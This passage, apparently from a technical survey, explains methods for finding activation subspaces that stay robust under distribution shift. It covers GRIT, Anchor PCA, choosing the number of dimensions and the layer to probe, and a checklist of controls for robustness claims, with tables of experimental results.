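Bai and colleagues checked these predictions on images of digits with two colour cues, using 96 features whose true nuisance directions they knew. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time in training, and both pointed to the wrong label in the test. Removing the true nuisance directions gave 80.3% accuracy.

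| Pairs | Variance of the weaker cue, relative to the stronger | Largest principal angle to the true subspace | Accuracy with both cues reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | about 7° | 60.5% |
| 256 | 1 | about 4° | 75.9% |
| 4,096 | 1 | about 1° | 80.0% |
| 256 | 1/64 | about 32° | 3.4% |
| 256 | 0 | about 86° | 0.02% |

Going from 64 pairs to 4,096 reduced the angle by a factor of eight, as the square-root rule predicts. But the last two rows show that the number of pairs matters much less than what they cover. If the pairs barely show one of the cues, the classifier keeps relying on it and gets almost everything wrong.

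### Results on pretrained image features

The main experiments used 512-dimensional features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, and only 240 or 256 pairs, fewer than the square-root rate requires. In one task, colour predicted a digit's label in training but usually indicated the wrong label in the test. Test accuracy was 17.0% with ordinary training and 67.9% with GRIT. Identifying every digit correctly would give 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. On birds with misleading backgrounds, GRIT raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 52.7% to 70.1%.

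GRIT improved all eight training methods that Bai and colleagues tried. The gain was small when the method already used good information about the nuisance. On the bird images, a method that used background labels to focus on the worst group reached 79.8% alone and 81.9% with GRIT.

In a third task, a classifier must tell city cars from country cars, and two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object, usually match the type of car. The table compares different mixes of pairs and two ways of choosing settings such as the number of directions to remove. One way maximises accuracy on the worst group in the validation data, and the other weights the groups by how common they were in training.

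| Pairs | Worst group (chosen by worst group) | Training mix (chosen by worst group) | Worst group (chosen by training mix) | Training mix (chosen by training mix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 96.8% | 27.4% | 97.1% |
| 256 background | 56.7% | 92.3% | 49.3% | 95.6% |
| 128 background, 128 object | 71.9% | 89.3% | 51.7% | 95.5% |
| 256 object | 43.8% | 95.5% | 44.0% | 95.5% |

The 71.9% figure depends on choosing the settings with examples of every shifted group, which someone preparing for an unknown shift would not have. The training-mix columns are closer to that situation, though the validation data still contained the shifted groups at low weight. In those columns, the gain over ordinary training falls from 51 points to 24, and using both kinds of pair is little better than using background pairs alone.

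The nuisance variation in these features is also far from low-dimensional. When the background changed, it took 151 of the 512 directions to account for 90% of the squared movement in the features. Removing a few directions can stop a classifier from relying on the background without erasing background information from the features.

### Keeping the directions that several sources share

Pairs are hard to make when nobody can vary the nuisance on purpose. Data from several environments, such as different websites or months, may still show which directions vary everywhere. Anchor PCA, the method of Seiter and colleagues, computes the top k principal components (PCs) in each of E environments. It then looks for one k-dimensional subspace that holds a lot of variance on average and also overlaps with the environments' own subspaces. If $\bar\Sigma$ is the average covariance and $\Pi_e$ is the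 matrix that projects onto environment e's top PCs, the method maximises

$$\operatorname{tr}(V^\top \bar\Sigma V) - \lambda \sum_{e=1}^{E} \lVert VV^\top - \Pi_e \rVert^2$$

The squared norm equals 2k minus twice the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles, so the penalty shrinks as the subspaces overlap more. Substituting this into the objective and dropping the constants leaves ordinary PCA on the matrix

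$$\bar\Sigma + c\,\bar\Pi, \qquad c = 2E\lambda$$

where $\bar\Pi$ is the average of the projection matrices. Along a direction that belongs to every environment's top-k subspace, this adds c to the variance. A direction found in only half of them gets c/2.

For example, suppose the toy network reads reviews from two websites. Site A covers many subjects in plain text, and site B covers few subjects but has wildly varying formatting. Sentiment varies equally on both. With k = 2 and c = 10, the variances are:

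| Direction | Site A | Site B | Average | Share of sites with it in their top two | Average plus 10 × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Subject | 24 | 1 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| Formatting | 1 | 20 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 |

PCA on the pooled data keeps subject and formatting, each of which varies strongly on only one site, and discards sentiment. Anchor PCA ranks sentiment, the shared direction, first. It still keeps subject second because it has to return two directions, but it would return only sentiment if set to return one.

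A subspace's *reconstruction error* is the variance it leaves out. If each environment's variance may grow by up to c along any direction within its own top-k subspace, Anchor PCA minimizes the worst-case error, averaged over environments. In the example, pooled PCA leaves out a variance of 9 on the existing data and Anchor PCA leaves out 10.5. If the variances grow by up to 10, the worst case is 19 for pooled PCA and 15.5 for Anchor PCA. As c increases without limit, the subspace Anchor PCA chooses is guaranteed to contain every direction shared by all the environments' top-k subspaces.

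The guarantee does not cover changes in the average activation, decreases in variance or rotations of the subspaces. This is a serious gap because changes in the average made up most of the measured movement in the platform game. The method also does not use labels, so if review length varied strongly on every site, Anchor PCA would treat it as a shared direction and might drop sentiment.

Seiter and colleagues tested the method on 16 chemical sensors whose responses drifted over three years. They fitted 20 directions to the first six batches of measurements and used them to recognise six gases in the last four. Pooled PCA reached an accuracy of 68.6% and the strictest version of Anchor PCA 75.6%, but a classifier on all 128 features reached 75.1%. Anchor PCA's average was higher than the full feature set's only because of one batch, where it was 18 points more accurate. On the other three,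 it was 4 to 7 points less accurate. Anchor PCA therefore compressed these data better than pooled PCA, but there is little sign that compression itself made the classifier more robust.

Anchor PCA can also choose worse directions than pooled PCA. When the researchers fitted both to the first eight batches, 20 pooled directions captured 95% of the variance in the ninth batch, while Anchor PCA captured 68%. A single direction held 92% of that batch's variance, and much of it lay outside the subspace Anchor PCA chose.

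The experiments with GRIT and Anchor PCA used images, sensor readings and stock returns, so they don't show whether either method works on a language model. The closest evidence for language models still comes from removing instruction-related directions.

### How many dimensions?

A common way to choose k is to plot the variance of each PC and look for the point where the curve flattens. With few examples, there may be no such point. Chandak and Yun (2026, *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*) simulated data with 100 examples, 1,000 features and 15 true dimensions, and found no clear bend in the curve. Two criteria based on distances between subspaces gave k = 12 and k = 14.

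Another option is to choose a number of dimensions, k, for which two halves of the data give similar subspaces. *Determining number of factors under stability considerations* (2024) defines the instability at k as the sine of the largest principal angle between the top-k subspaces of two random halves, and repeats the calculation over many splits. Instability doesn't always increase with k. If the variances are 10, 5, 4.9 and 1, the subspaces should be similar at k = 1 and k = 3 but not at k = 2, because the gap between the second and third variances, which the Davis–Kahan theorem uses to bound the angle, is only 0.1.

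*Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses* (2021) illustrates how much the gaps matter. When the variances fell steeply, the first seven components were reproducible even in smaller samples. In a harder case, only the first two were reproducible, and only with 250 or 500 examples.

Chandak and Yun prove that an even split is best for this kind of comparison, but that recovering a direction from split data requires a larger gap than recovering it from the full sample. Comparing halves can therefore rule out a direction that the full sample would have identified correctly. A more serious limitation is that random halves come from the same population, so they can give exactly the same direction even when it will be useless elsewhere. Splitting the data by source is a closer test of a real shift.

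A third approach is to try several values of k and see whether the result changes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) did this for probes on Qwen3-1.7B's activation just before it answers a factual question. The probes predicted, among other things, whether the answer would be correct and, if not, whether the model would refuse or make something up. Varying the number of PCs from 4 to 64 changed each probe's peak accuracy by at most 5 points.

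But some of the effects under study were just as small. With 16 PCs, the refusal probe was 7.4 points better than the best classifier that used only information about the question, and the correctness probe was 2.4 points better. The sweep also used training and test questions from the same benchmark, so it doesn't show which k would transfer best.

### How many examples, and which layer?

A subspace is easier to estimate with more examples, though adding environments may help more. Seiter and colleagues simulated ten-dimensional data from five environments that shared two directions. Anchor PCA found the right number of shared directions in 64% of the easier runs and 24% of the harder ones with 50 examples per environment, and in all runs with 5,000.

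With two environments and eight dimensions, even 100,000 examples per environment gave the right number in only 68% and 57% of runs. This is partly because any two five-dimensional subspaces of an eight-dimensional space share at least two directions, and they can easily come close to sharing a third by chance. Two environments are less ambiguous when k is much smaller than d, but they still aren't enough to tell whether a direction would survive in a third environment.

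The car experiment supports the same conclusion, since 128 pairs of each kind worked better than 256 pairs of either kind alone. So do the results of Stacey and colleagues, whose correctness probes improved little on new datasets when trained on four times as much data.

The best layer to probe depends on the property and the model. In Kazei's experiments, the correctness probes peaked between layers 13 and 18 in all three main models. The refusal probe peaked at layer 28, the last one, in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, but at layer 19 in Gemma 2 2B. For correctness on obscure questions in Qwen, nearly every layer was within one standard deviation of the best, so the exact peak is not very informative.

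Picking the best of 29 layers also inflates the score, because some layer will do well by luck. Kazei's test with shuffled labels indicated that an advantage of about one point is not evidence of a real signal. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another removes this bias.

The best layer for the old data may not be the best for the new, as with the medical truth probes. When the shift is unknown, a partial remedy is to leave out one source at a time and choose the layer, k and any penalties by how well they work on the omitted source. Seiter and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty this way. In 18 tests on the gas data, the resulting subspaces captured more variance in later batches than pooled PCA 14 times, tied twice and did worse twice. The method is reliable only to the extent that future shifts resemble past ones.

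### Checks for a claim of robustness

A subspace can appear robust for reasons that have nothing to do with stable directions. These checks rule out the most common ones:

- Compare it with a well-tuned classifier on the full activation. Otherwise an improvement over a weak baseline, such as pooled PCA on the gas data, can look like a benefit of using fewer dimensions.
- Compare it with the same number of top-variance PCs. Much of the movement caused by a shift often lies along these directions, so an elaborate method may have found little that plain PCA would miss.
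- Compare it with random subspaces of the same size. Having fewer weights can reduce overfitting whichever directions they use, so only this control isolates the benefit of the chosen ones.
- Compare it with a classifier that sees only the input. Kazei's correctness probe for Qwen was 82.4% accurate, but a classifier given the question's surface features, subject and expected difficulty reached 80.0%.
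- Keep shifted data out of every choice, including k, the layer, the penalty and the stopping point. Such data would not exist before an unknown shift, and using them roughly doubled GRIT's apparent gain on the car images.
- Test more than one model. When Kazei moved correctness probes between three sets of questions without refitting, Llama's kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common outcome, while the advantage collapsed in Qwen and Gemma.
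- Test more than one kind of shift, because protection against one can increase vulnerability to another. Removing background directions from the car features raised accuracy to 88.5% when only the background was misleading. When only the object was misleading, it lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 68.4%.
- Report accuracy on the original distribution as well. The GRIT classifier that did best on the worst group of cars was 7.5 points less accurate than ordinary training on the training mix, which may be a bad trade if shifts are rare.
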